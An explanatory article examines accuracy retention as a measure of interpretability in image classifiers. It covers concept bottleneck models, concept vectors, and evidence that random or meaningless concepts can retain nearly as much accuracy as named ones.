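# Accuracy retention as a measure of interpretability

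## What is compared, and the terms needed

Accuracy retention is a score for how fully people can restate the internal state of a trained neural network in terms they have names for. Researchers have used it mostly on networks that classify images. They convert the numbers that a network computes from an image into scores for nameable properties, such as "striped" or "has a long beak", and train a new classifier on those scores alone. They then divide its accuracy by that of a classifier that uses the original numbers. A result close to 100% means that almost no accuracy was lost by using the named scores instead. Some researchers treat this as a measure of interpretability, which is how well people can understand what a network computes. Others doubt that it measures understanding at all. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "interpretable" to make several different claims.

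### Representations and linear probes

An image classifier has a large part, called the backbone, and a small part, called the final classifier. The backbone processes the pixels through many layers and produces a list of D numbers, called the representation of the image, where D is usually between a few hundred and a few thousand. The final classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The representation is its only source of information about the image. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, the 212th might rise with fur, with brown backgrounds and with certain kinds of lettering.

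To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the backbone, so that its weights no longer change, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reports that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Because a linear classifier can only weight and add its inputs, high probe accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that takes little further computation to extract. The retention comparison divides by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the raw representation.

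### Concepts as directions

A list of D numbers is also a point in a D-dimensional space, so researchers can look for concepts as directions in that space. The standard method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). They collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, ran both through a trained network, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups of representations. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface, and the vector perpendicular to it points towards "striped". They called this a concept activation vector, shortened here to "concept vector". Multiplying a representation by the concept vector entry by entry and adding up the products gives the concept score, which is large when the image's representation lies far along the striped direction.

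The procedure can produce a vector even if the network has learned nothing about stripes, because a linear classifier returns some direction for any two sets of photographs, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs, and rejected it unless the results stayed consistent.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to get a direction. One is to take the difference between the average representations of positive and negative examples. Another is matrix factorization, which finds recurrent directions in the data without labels. Somebody names these directions afterwards, so each name is a guess about the direction.

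One concept is rarely enough to identify what an image shows, so researchers assemble a concept library of M concepts and compute M scores per image. Libraries differ widely in size and origin. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-3 to list typical features of each class, and the resulting library had 4,751 words and phrases. The paper also used libraries of 200 visual concepts built from image fragments. These concepts have no names, so a person has to recognise them by looking.

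### Concept bottleneck models

The other source of the comparison is a kind of network that predicts concepts on the way to its answer. Researchers had built systems that did this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks then overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea. A concept bottleneck model maps the input to a set of concepts that people specified in advance, then uses only those concepts to predict the label. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the label was one of 200 species.

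An advantage of the bottleneck model is that users can correct its intermediate values. If a radiologist thinks that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that one value and the model recomputes its grade. The loss of accuracy was modest. On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test images and the best bottleneck model 19.9%, while two stricter ways of training the bottleneck gave error rates of about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The ratio of the bird accuracies (80.1% to 82.5%) is about 97%, but this is not accuracy retention in the sense used here, because the figures come from separately trained networks.

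*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, uses essentially the same definition and states its main assumption, which is that the input contains no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Real concept lists often don't meet this assumption. The information they omit is then either lost at the bottleneck or passes through it in some unintended form.

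Training a bottleneck from scratch requires images that people have labelled with every concept, which few datasets have. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids this by freezing a network that has already been trained, projecting its representations onto a library of concept vectors, and training only a small classifier on the resulting scores. This arrangement provides the other half of the retention comparison. However, a network trained only to predict labels may not have a representation organised around the concepts, a risk that the original bottleneck models mostly avoid. Koh and colleagues had already seen signs of this when linear probes on their ordinary bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models.

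### One network, two accuracies

Shen and colleagues compare the ImageNet accuracy of two linear classifiers. One of the networks they use is ViT-B, the base-sized version of the Vision Transformer, a widely used image architecture. A classifier on ViT-B's representation reaches 80.58%, and a classifier on concept scores computed from that representation reaches 78.50%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 97.42%, which they call the accuracy retention rate.

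Out of every 10,000 test images, the classifier on the raw representation gets 8,058 right and the classifier on concept scores gets 7,850. The difference of 208 is net, so the concept classifier might fail on 500 images that the other gets right and succeed on 292 that the other gets wrong. The ratio of the two accuracies, 97.42%, is therefore not the share of the network's decisions that the concepts reproduce. Shen and colleagues also report this figure without stating the library or the number of active concepts, and both choices can change it.

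### Scoring the concepts or scoring the representation

This kind of ratio depends on both a representation and a set of concepts, so we can learn about one only by holding the other fixed.

If the representation stays fixed, the comparison measures the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The raw representation gave 70.1% accuracy. Scores for 170 concepts with labelled example images gave 52.0%, and scores for 527 concepts from text descriptions gave 60.0%. The retained shares are about 74% and 86%, and since the representation is the same throughout, the difference between them comes from the concept libraries. This doesn't show that text makes better concepts, because the text library was also three times as large. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the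 labelled library was too coarse for the fine-grained classes. When they gave a second classifier the raw representation to correct what the concepts had missed, accuracy with the labelled concepts rose to 68.0%. That figure no longer measures the concepts, because the second classifier can use information that bypasses them.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this use into a formal criterion. They call a set of concepts complete to the extent that the network's predictions can be recovered from the concept scores, and measure this with a similar ratio that also corrects for lucky guesses. Their example shows why the criterion has to apply to whole sets. Suppose the input is m fair coin flips and the network outputs whether the number of heads is odd. The output can be recovered exactly from all m flips, but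 only guessed from m − 1 of them. Removing any one flip therefore lowers completeness from 1 to 0, even though all the flips matter equally.

When the method of choosing concepts stays fixed and the network changes, the measure compares representations. Shen and colleagues intend it for this purpose, which they explicitly distinguish from ranking methods of interpretation. ViT-L, the large version of the same architecture, reaches 87.99% accuracy from its representation and 86.85% from concept scores, so it retains 98.70%, while ViT-B retains 97.42%. Shen and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in how interpretable the representations are, and they report that more accurate representations tend to score higher.

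The same strategy appears outside vision. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares codecs, networks that compress speech, by how well a classifier can still identify a speaker's accent from the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Some codecs preserve more accent information than others, so comparing raw accuracy would favor them. To correct for this, the study subtracts the score that each codec's own raw representation achieves, where Shen and colleagues would divide by it. The features have no names, so any claim that they are understandable needs separate support.

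Even when the method is the same, the concept vectors differ between networks. Each network has its own representation space, and a direction in one has no set meaning in another, so the researcher has to compute "striped" separately for each. A higher score for one network may therefore reflect a better organised representation or just a better concept vector. Besides being different sizes, the two Vision Transformers had different pre-training and took images of different resolutions, 512 by 512 pixels for ViT-L and 224 by 224 for ViT-B. Any of these differences could have contributed to the extra 1.28 points of retention.

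If only one network is tested with one library, we cannot tell how much each contributes to a low score. The library may lack the right concepts, or the representation may contain information that no list of nameable concepts would capture.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Someone who calls a representation interpretable because it retains accuracy might be claiming that the named concepts suffice for the task, that the network uses those concepts, or that a person can follow them. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

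Retained accuracy bears directly on sufficiency. If ViT-B's M concept scores support 78.50% accuracy, they contain enough information to get 78.50% of the answers right, regardless of any argument about human psychology. But this accuracy does not show that the scores track the concepts they are named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that random projections, which stand for no concept, can also reach competitive accuracy. Checking the scores against correct concept labels would show whether the one labelled "striped" follows the stripes in the image.

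A claim that a network uses a concept is a claim about the original network. Kim and colleagues tested such claims by measuring how the network's "zebra" score changes when the representation moves slightly in the "striped" direction. This sensitivity is ∇h(r) · v, where r is the representation, h is the part of the original network that computes the zebra score from it, and v is the concept vector. In the retention rate of Shen and colleagues, the accuracy from concept scores does not depend on h, because they train a replacement classifier. So a network might identify zebras by the dry grass around them, and a replacement could still do very well using a "striped" score that the original classifier ignored. Editing that score would change the replacement's answer but not the original network's.

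The sensitivity test can flag a concept as important when the network doesn't use it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a network that responds only to an animal's colour, and a dataset in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector for "cat" will then lie close to the vector for "white", so the test may flag "cat" as important. To show that a concept has a causal effect, one would have to change the concept in the input and keep everything else the same.

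The obvious way to test whether a person can follow the concepts is with human participants. The same review describes a study in which 50 participants had to work out whether a network was relying on the object in a picture or on a caption printed across the bottom. With maps that highlighted influential pixels, 52% got it right, about the rate expected from guessing, while with concept sensitivities they were almost always right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses an automated substitute, a score in which a language model writes a description of a feature and then has to predict which unseen passages of text activate it. The score doesn't include task accuracy, so a feature could do well on it and still be useless for classification.

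Conversely, a set of concepts may have a very high completeness score and still make no coherent sense to people, as Yeh and colleagues noted in 2019. They suggested that the network may then be relying on something that is hard to explain. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a similar problem. It lists the ability to predict the label from the concepts alone as one of three aims of concept bottleneck models, and reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Clarity* (2026) therefore scores a model by the harmonic mean of accuracy, the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image, and the share of active concepts that are correct. A model whose active concepts are nearly all wrong gets a score near zero however well it classifies.

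## Projecting a representation onto concepts

Researchers compute concept scores by choosing a list of concepts, assigning a vector to each, and multiplying the representation by the matrix of these vectors. The concepts' names don't affect the scores. How much of the representation the scores preserve depends only on how many vectors there are and where they point.

### Four concept libraries

Shen and colleagues built four libraries and used each one separately. Three consist of pieces of images. For these, they drew ten images at random from every ImageNet class, scaled them to 224 by 224 pixels and cut each into 16 square patches. In a variant, they divided the images into irregular segments instead. Many patches were redundant, so they kept a random 20 per class, or 20,000 in all, and made 200 concepts from them in three different ways.

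The concepts in the simplest library are single patches drawn at random from each class, so one might be a beak and another a blurred corner of lawn. (The paper's formula requires at least one patch per class, which would make 1,000 concepts for ImageNet, but the paper gives the library's size as 200.) The second library comes from k-means clustering, which groups patches with similar representations. A group might hold mostly fur or mostly sky, and a person looking through it has a fair chance of seeing what its patches share.

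The third library also groups patches, but it learns the groups end to end, together with a linear classifier on the resulting scores, to get as many ImageNet labels right as possible. This objective does not reward groups that look coherent to a person. It also gives the library an advantage on any measure based on accuracy.

The fourth library holds the phrases from GPT-3. The researchers asked it for the typical features of each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that include it. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases for things that seemed absent from the training images. This left 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, 892 for CIFAR-100, 370 for CUB-200 (the bird photographs), and 143 for CIFAR-10 (a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100).

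Some of the surviving phrases come close to naming the answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, the network correctly classifies a dowitcher, a wading bird, and the most important concept is "a sandpiper". Dowitchers belong to the sandpiper family, so this explanation narrows down the species but doesn't describe anything visible in the picture.

### From a concept to a vector

To compute the vector for a concept made of n patches, Shen and colleagues run each patch through the network and take the mean of the n representations. If the concept has only one patch, its vector is that patch's representation.

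A phrase comes with no example images, so the method uses CLIP, which takes an image and a phrase and returns a score for how well they match. For "striped", the method computes this score, y, for every training image. It then uses ordinary least squares to find the vector c that minimises the average of (y − cᵀx)², where x is the image's representation. The resulting vector captures what CLIP scores as striped, to the extent that a linear function of this network's representation can predict those scores. Errors in CLIP's scores, such as confusing stripes with fences, therefore carry over to the vector.

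The fit also limits how varied the vectors can be. CLIP's score is the dot product of an image vector and a phrase vector, each with 512 entries in the version used here (ViT-B/16). In the exact least-squares solution, every concept vector is c = At, where t is the phrase vector and A is a matrix shared by all phrases. The 4,751 ImageNet vectors would then span at most 512 dimensions, even for a network whose representation has 2,048. In effect, the fit would estimate CLIP's image vector from the network's representation, and the concept scores would compare this estimate with each phrase vector. Shen and colleagues normalise the scores and train the vectors gradually, so their vectors may exceed this limit, but the number of phrases can still overstate how many independent directions a library contains.

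The M concept vectors are the columns of a D × M matrix C. Projecting x onto them gives the concept scores Cᵀx, a list of M numbers, each the dot product of one concept vector with x.

Shen and colleagues describe each score as its concept's contribution to the representation, but this is only loosely true because concept vectors overlap. If a library contains both "a long beak" and "a long bill", the same part of x raises both scores, and adding up the concept vectors in proportion to their scores would count that part twice. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) compute contributions in a stricter sense by searching for a small set of weights with which the concept vectors add up to approximately x, and using those weights as the concept scores.

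### When the projection loses nothing

Suppose a representation has only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the library has two concepts with the vectors c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (1, −1). Call them "striped" and "furry". The scores are

s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂.

An image with the representation (3, 1) gets the scores s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 2. x₁ is half the sum of the two scores, and x₂ is half their difference. Suppose the label is "zebra" whenever x₁ is positive. A classifier that predicts "zebra" whenever s₁ + s₂ is positive will match the label on every image, so the concepts retain all the accuracy.

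Giving the concepts unrelated names would not change the accuracy, because the calculation doesn't use the names. But the names do affect what a reader concludes. The classifier gives both scores equal weight, so a reader who trusts the names will believe that it recognises zebras by their stripes and fur. In fact, the label depends on x₁, which may have nothing to do with either.

Projecting onto c₁ alone would lose the information needed to determine the label. The representations (3, 1) and (−1, 5) both get a score of 4, but only the first is labeled a zebra.

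The scores determine x if the concept vectors span all D dimensions of the representation, which requires at least D vectors. Multiplying the scores by (CCᵀ)⁻¹C then recovers x, but classification doesn't require recovering x. A linear classifier computes wᵀx for each class, where w is that class's list of weights. If w is a weighted sum of the concept vectors, w = Cv, then wᵀx = vᵀ(Cᵀx), so a classifier on the concept scores with weights v computes the same value. Only the differences between the classes' values affect the prediction, so a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 depends on at most nine directions. Projecting a 2,048-dimensional representation onto 143 concepts could therefore discard most of it without changing the classifier's predictions.

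Gong and colleagues use the condition for full recovery to choose concepts. Their algorithm starts from a pool of candidates that a language model has described and rated. At each step it adds the concept that most improves the reconstruction of image representations, and it rejects any concept whose vector is a combination of those already chosen. Averaged over 11 datasets, the classifier reached 86.97% accuracy on the reconstructed representations, which is 99.5% of the 87.38% that a linear probe reached on the original ones. Because the algorithm picks concepts for their ability to rebuild the representation, this result is mainly evidence that the reconstruction worked. Gong and colleagues also had people evaluate how understandable the concepts are.

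### A theorem about random directions

If concept names don't matter to the calculation, meaningless vectors should also work, given enough of them. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) work out how many are needed when each entry is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the representation varies at least a little in every direction. Let λ_max be its variance in the direction where it varies most. Take any linear function of the representation, f(x) = wᵀx + b, and choose the linear function of the M random scores that copies it best. The expected squared error of this copy is at most

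λ_max (1 − M/D) ‖w‖² when M is smaller than D, and 0 when M is at least D.

Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. The M random vectors span an M-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional space, and a classifier on the scores can reproduce the part of w that lies in that subspace. Because the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, it captures on average a share M/D of w's squared length. The remaining share, 1 − M/D, produces the error, which the data can magnify by a factor of at most λ_max, and this gives the bound. With two dimensions and one random vector, half of the squared length is lost on average. With two random vectors nothing is lost, because they almost never lie along the same line.

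The theorem covers a single number, but one can apply it to each class's score in turn. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that classification accuracy may be a poor test of whether a concept layer has learned anything meaningful, since a random layer can also do well.

The bound applies to errors in class scores, which don't translate directly into lost accuracy. A copy can get every class's score wrong and still rank the right class first. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, especially if it pushes most weights towards zero. The result applies when the classifier receives all M scores, so it gives no guarantee once researchers zero out some of the concepts.

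### Library sizes and network widths

Shen and colleagues tested 14 networks from four families. In the standard versions of these networks, the representation has 512 entries (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), 768 (ViT-B, Swin-T, Swin-S, ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S), 1,024 (ViT-L, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B), 1,536 (ConvNeXt-L) or 2,048 (the three larger ResNets). The table gives the theorem's factor 1 − M/D for each combination of library size and width, assuming random concept vectors.

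| Library | M | D = 512 | D = 768 | D = 1,024 | D = 1,536 | D = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet phrases | 4,751 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 phrases | 892 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% | 56% |
| CUB-200 phrases | 370 | 28% | 52% | 64% | 76% | 82% |
| Visual concepts | 200 | 61% | 74% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 phrases | 143 | 72% | 81% | 86% | 91% | 93% |

A linear classifier using 4,751 random directions could match the original on all 14 networks, so a retention rate near 100% from a library this size is not evidence that the phrases are good descriptions. The CIFAR-100 library is large enough that the same is true for seven of the networks.

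The phrase vectors may well preserve less than random ones would. Related phrases have similar vectors, and the least-squares fit may confine them all to 512 dimensions, which would miss a third of the dimensions in ViT-B's representation.

The three smaller libraries are a harder test for random directions. A classifier for 200 bird species depends on at most 199 directions, so 370 well-chosen concept vectors could span them all, while 370 random vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space would leave up to 82% of the worst-case error. If real representations varied about equally in all directions, a high score from the bird library would be evidence about the concepts. But the experiments suggest that small random libraries do much better than the table implies.

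### Roman law and invented words

In 2023, according to Srivastava and colleagues, An Yan and co-workers found that a randomly selected set of concepts approached the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grew. A theorem explaining this problem came later.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) made the concepts as irrelevant as they could. One of their libraries consists of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "ecclesiastical". Another has 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "qfggdblkkli". For comparison, they used phrases that GPT-3 had written for the classes.

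The task was ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and the network was a ResNet-50. A vision-language model called SAIL scored how well each image matched each word. A concept encoder then learned to predict these scores from the ResNet's representation, and a final classifier learned to predict the class from the encoder's output.

When the encoder was linear, the Roman law terms and the random strings each gave more than 85% accuracy. The GPT-3 phrases gave 87.96%, and a linear probe on the raw representation gave 91.30%. Replacing the GPT-3 phrases with random strings therefore lowered accuracy by less than three points.

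Tapli and colleagues explain this by noting that two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. If the encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_c and the classifier multiplies the result by W_f, the output is (W_f W_c)x, which is also what a linear probe computes. They conclude that such a model bypasses its bottleneck entirely, and they find the same structure in several influential designs, including the post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

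The argument holds fully only if the concept vectors span the whole representation, since otherwise the product W_f W_c cannot equal every matrix. With few concepts, or many similar ones, the classifier cannot reproduce some linear probes. The gap between 87.96% and 91.30% suggests that the bottleneck did limit the classifier, although the sparsity penalty on the classifier's weights may also have contributed. A linear bottleneck restricts the classifier to linear probes within the span of the concept vectors, and two concept libraries with unrelated meanings can have much the same span.

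### Fewer directions than dimensions

On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random unit-length directions, which were not derived from words. They kept these directions fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the scores. The representations came from a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder could reconstruct the original representation with less error.

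They then built bottlenecks from ordinary concept sources: a richly annotated image collection called Broden, a general-knowledge database called ConceptNet, and phrases written by GPT. These bottlenecks did only marginally better than ones built from the same number of random directions.

The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues requires as many random directions as the representation has entries to guarantee zero error, but it assumes that the representations fill all D dimensions. When they don't, fewer directions can be enough. In the two-dimensional example, if every image satisfies x₂ = 2x₁, then the first score is s₁ = x₁ + 2x₁ = 3x₁, and both entries can be recovered from it.

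Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. If all representations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, one can write each as x = Uz, where z has only m entries. Projecting x onto random directions P gives the scores PUz. With at least m directions, one can almost certainly solve for z from these scores, and then recover x and the original classifier's answer. The number of concepts therefore has to reach m, which may be far smaller than D.

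Real representations are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace. For curved surfaces, the researchers rely on a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how well random projections preserve the distances between points. The number of directions needed then grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of D, and the classifier may have to be non-linear to use the preserved information. There is evidence from realistic datasets that representations do lie near low-dimensional surfaces, though the researchers stress that there may be exceptions. To the extent that representations do, even the libraries of 143, 200 and 370 concepts may be large enough for random directions to do well.

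### Accurate classifiers on wrong concepts

The vectors researchers use may still be meaningful, because a library can span the representation and also have the right names. To test whether the names are right, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. In their version of the task, each image contains one object and belongs to one of 36 classes.

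They classified the images from the concept scores in two ways. One classifier was trained on the scores, as usual. The other was a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class, so it works only if the score for "red" indicates red. The table shows the results for concept vectors learned from different kinds of labels. "Concept accuracy" is how often the projection correctly indicates whether a concept is present in the task's images.

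| Labels used to learn the concept vectors | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

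The trained classifier's accuracy is at or near 100% in every row, so it doesn't show whether a projection is sound. The classifier needs only scores that differ consistently between classes, so it can learn to classify accurately even when the concepts are misnamed. The fixed rule can't adjust for wrong names, and with the detector's labels its accuracy is barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

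The row with random noise shows that wrong labels aren't always harmful. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive that label errors do no damage if they are uncorrelated, across images, with every entry of the representation. Random errors cancel out in this way, but systematic errors don't, such as those of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever an image contains water.

The detector's low score under the fixed rule seems to come from missed concepts. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and detected little in drawings of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a projection that learns to predict that most concepts are absent will be right about most of them but unable to identify the object.

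### Proposed remedies

Srivastava and colleagues try to improve the concept labels. Language models sometimes propose concepts that no picture can show, such as "loud music", which one earlier system used. Their method uses Grounding DINO to find each candidate concept in the images and draw a box around it. It discards low-confidence boxes, drops concepts that the detector never finds, and trains the concept layer on the remaining labels. They also limit the number of concepts used in each decision, to prevent a large concept library from achieving high accuracy through size alone. The Elements result shows that labelling with a detector can fail badly when the images are unlike its training images, but it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

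Tapli and colleagues instead change the encoder by inserting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers. This keeps the encoder and the classifier from combining into one linear step. With this change, the choice of concepts made a large difference. On ImageNet100, random strings gave an accuracy roughly 25 points lower than GPT-3 phrases, and the results varied more over ten runs.

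The change also lowers accuracy when the concepts are sensible, from 87.96% to 82.27%. The researchers raised it to about 85.5% by training the final classifier to imitate a linear probe on the raw representation. This step left the concept scores unchanged but raised the share of accuracy retained from 90% to nearly 94%, so part of any retention rate reflects how the final classifier was trained.

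A non-linear step does not guarantee that the concepts carry their intended meaning either. The proof by Schmalwasser and colleagues also covers random scores passed through an invertible non-linear function, if the classifier is flexible enough to undo the function. It does not cover the ReLU encoder, because that encoder can destroy information and the classifier after it is linear. Tapli and colleagues still recommend further checks on whether their final models carry label information outside the named concepts.

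They also propose testing a library before training anything. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest match scores, convert these scores into probabilities, and compute the entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and highest, at about 4.61, when all 100 have equal scores. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the GPT-3 phrases had an average entropy of 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57.

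This separation depends heavily on the vision-language model. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that with CLIP in place of SAIL, the GPT-3 phrases and the Roman law terms practically tied, at 4.479 and 4.480 (lower is better). On the bird photographs, the Roman law terms scored 4.422, better than the 4.456 for the birds' own annotated attributes. The supplement describes the separation as consistent across models, but its CLIP figures contradict this. This matters for the retention rate because Shen and colleagues use CLIP to label their phrases.

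Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend examining the projection directly. When the concept vectors come from a separate collection of images, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish those images from the task's images. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less one should trust the vectors. On Elements, a measure based on this idea, which requires no concept labels for the task, had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

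They measure how large the errors are in labels that come from a model, and how strongly those errors correlate with the representation. This requires some true labels. Grounding DINO had a slightly better (lower) correlation, at 0.142, than CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, even though its projection did far worse than theirs under the fixed rule. An average over concepts can hide this kind of failure, because the fixed rule needs shape, colour and texture to be right at once.

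### What a random-concept control would change

A simpler safeguard is to repeat the measurement with meaningless concepts and report both results. The control should use the same number of concepts, fit the vectors and train the classifier in the same way, and be repeated over several random draws. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant with irrelevant concepts should become standard. Shen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

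On ImageNet100 with a linear encoder, the GPT-3 phrases retain 96% of the raw accuracy (87.96 out of 91.30), but random strings retain at least 93%. At most three of the 96 percentage points therefore depend on having sensible concepts, and the phrases cover less than half of the distance between the random strings and the raw representation. This comparison makes the 96% score weaker evidence that nameable concepts capture what the network has learned.

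With a library as large as the set of ImageNet phrases, a control that uses the same number of random directions could in principle retain 100% of the accuracy of every network that Shen and colleagues tested. If ViT-B's 97.42% came from that library with all scores in use, it would be lower than random directions allow, and the missing 2.58% would reflect how much the phrase vectors fail to span. Testing whether meaning helps requires a number of concepts small enough that the same number of random directions would clearly retain less than 100%.

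A control that uses random directions shows what accuracy is possible with a given number of scores. One that uses meaningless words also accounts for CLIP's contribution, because the words go through CLIP in the same way as the real phrases. Meaningless words can be very hard to outperform. If the least-squares fit is exact, all sets of phrases whose CLIP vectors span all 512 dimensions yield concept vectors with the same span, so an unrestricted linear classifier could do equally well with bird attributes and with random strings. For the visual libraries, patches from unrelated photographs could serve as the same kind of control.

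Comparing networks requires a separate control for each. By the theorem, 200 random directions leave a factor of 61% for ResNet-18 and 90% for ResNet-50, and the actual losses also depend on how many dimensions each network's representations occupy. One network might therefore retain more accuracy than another with any library, even a meaningless one. A difference in retained accuracy would suggest that one network is easier to describe in words only if it exceeded the difference between their random baselines.

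Some vectors in a library may be misnamed even if the library clearly beats its control. A vector learned as "striped" from unsuitable images can pick up another property that helps separate the classes, and it would then outperform a random direction without tracking stripes. Detecting this requires images with known concepts, or a fixed rule like the one for Elements.

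## Limiting the number of concepts

With enough concept vectors, a projection can keep all of a representation's accuracy whether or not the concepts mean anything. Using many concepts also makes explanations too long for anyone to read. Srivastava and colleagues give an example from LaBo, a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are phrases written by a language model. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by the weight the classifier gives it. For one photograph of a brightly coloured bird, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each and all its other concepts together contributed 41.25, so someone who reads only the top five learns almost nothing about the decision.

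Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem in their classifiers. With all 4,751 ImageNet phrases active, many concepts contributed about equally to a class such as "baseball". When they kept only about five phrases per image, a few concepts stood out. Their interpretability score therefore includes a limit on the number of concepts the classifier receives per image. Other researchers limit the number of concepts per class or the size of the whole library, so a limit of five means something different in each case.

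### The cut-off rule

Shen and colleagues choose a sparsity ratio s, the share of concept scores to set to zero. For each image, they rank the M scores by absolute value, from smallest to largest. The absolute value at position sM, rounded up, becomes the cut-off t. Each score a is then replaced by

a × max(|a| − t, 0).

Suppose an image has the scores 5, −4, 3, 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.6. The third-smallest absolute value is 3, so the cut-off t is 3. The score of 5 exceeds the cut-off by 2 and becomes 10. The score of −4 exceeds it by 1 in absolute value and stays at −4. The other three scores become zero. Because strongly negative scores can survive, the classifier may rely on a concept that the image seems to lack.

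The ranking is different for each image, so the phrases kept for a zebra will differ from those kept for a teapot. Shen and colleagues train a new linear classifier on the remaining scores for every ratio they test. The instructions for their released code follow the same order and end with a separate script that computes the interpretability score.

The rule also distorts the scores it keeps. In the example, 5 and −4 were close in size before the cut-off and far apart after it. Even if s = 0 and the cut-off is zero, the formula squares each score but keeps its sign, so 5 becomes 25 and −4 becomes −16. The theorem about random directions assumes that the classifier receives the plain projection, so if the code follows the printed formula, the guarantee of zero error doesn't carry over exactly to any ratio, including zero. Some of ViT-B's accuracy loss could come from this distortion rather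 than from missing concepts.

Random directions can still do well under the rule. If s = 0 and there are very many random concept vectors c, a classifier on the concept scores can imitate a raw classifier with weights w by giving each squared score the weight cᵀw. By symmetry, the weighted sum is close to a constant times ‖x‖ wᵀx, where ‖x‖ is the length of the representation. That length is the same for every class, so the classes keep the order that wᵀx gives them. (This ignores any constant that the raw classifier adds to each class.) The non-linear rule therefore does not replace a random-concept control.

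Shen and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the surviving scores unchanged, and it gave higher results for all five ResNets on the bird photographs. Both versions select concepts by the size of their scores, which is a poor guide to their usefulness. A phrase that scores highly on nearly every photograph takes up a place without helping to tell the classes apart. Near-synonyms such as "a long beak" and "a long bill" can take up two places while conveying the same thing.

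### From a curve to one number

The best number of concepts depends on the task and on the reader, so Shen and colleagues avoid choosing one. They define the Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) as the area under the curve of accuracy retention against the sparsity ratio:

IIS = ∫₀¹ ARR(s) ds.

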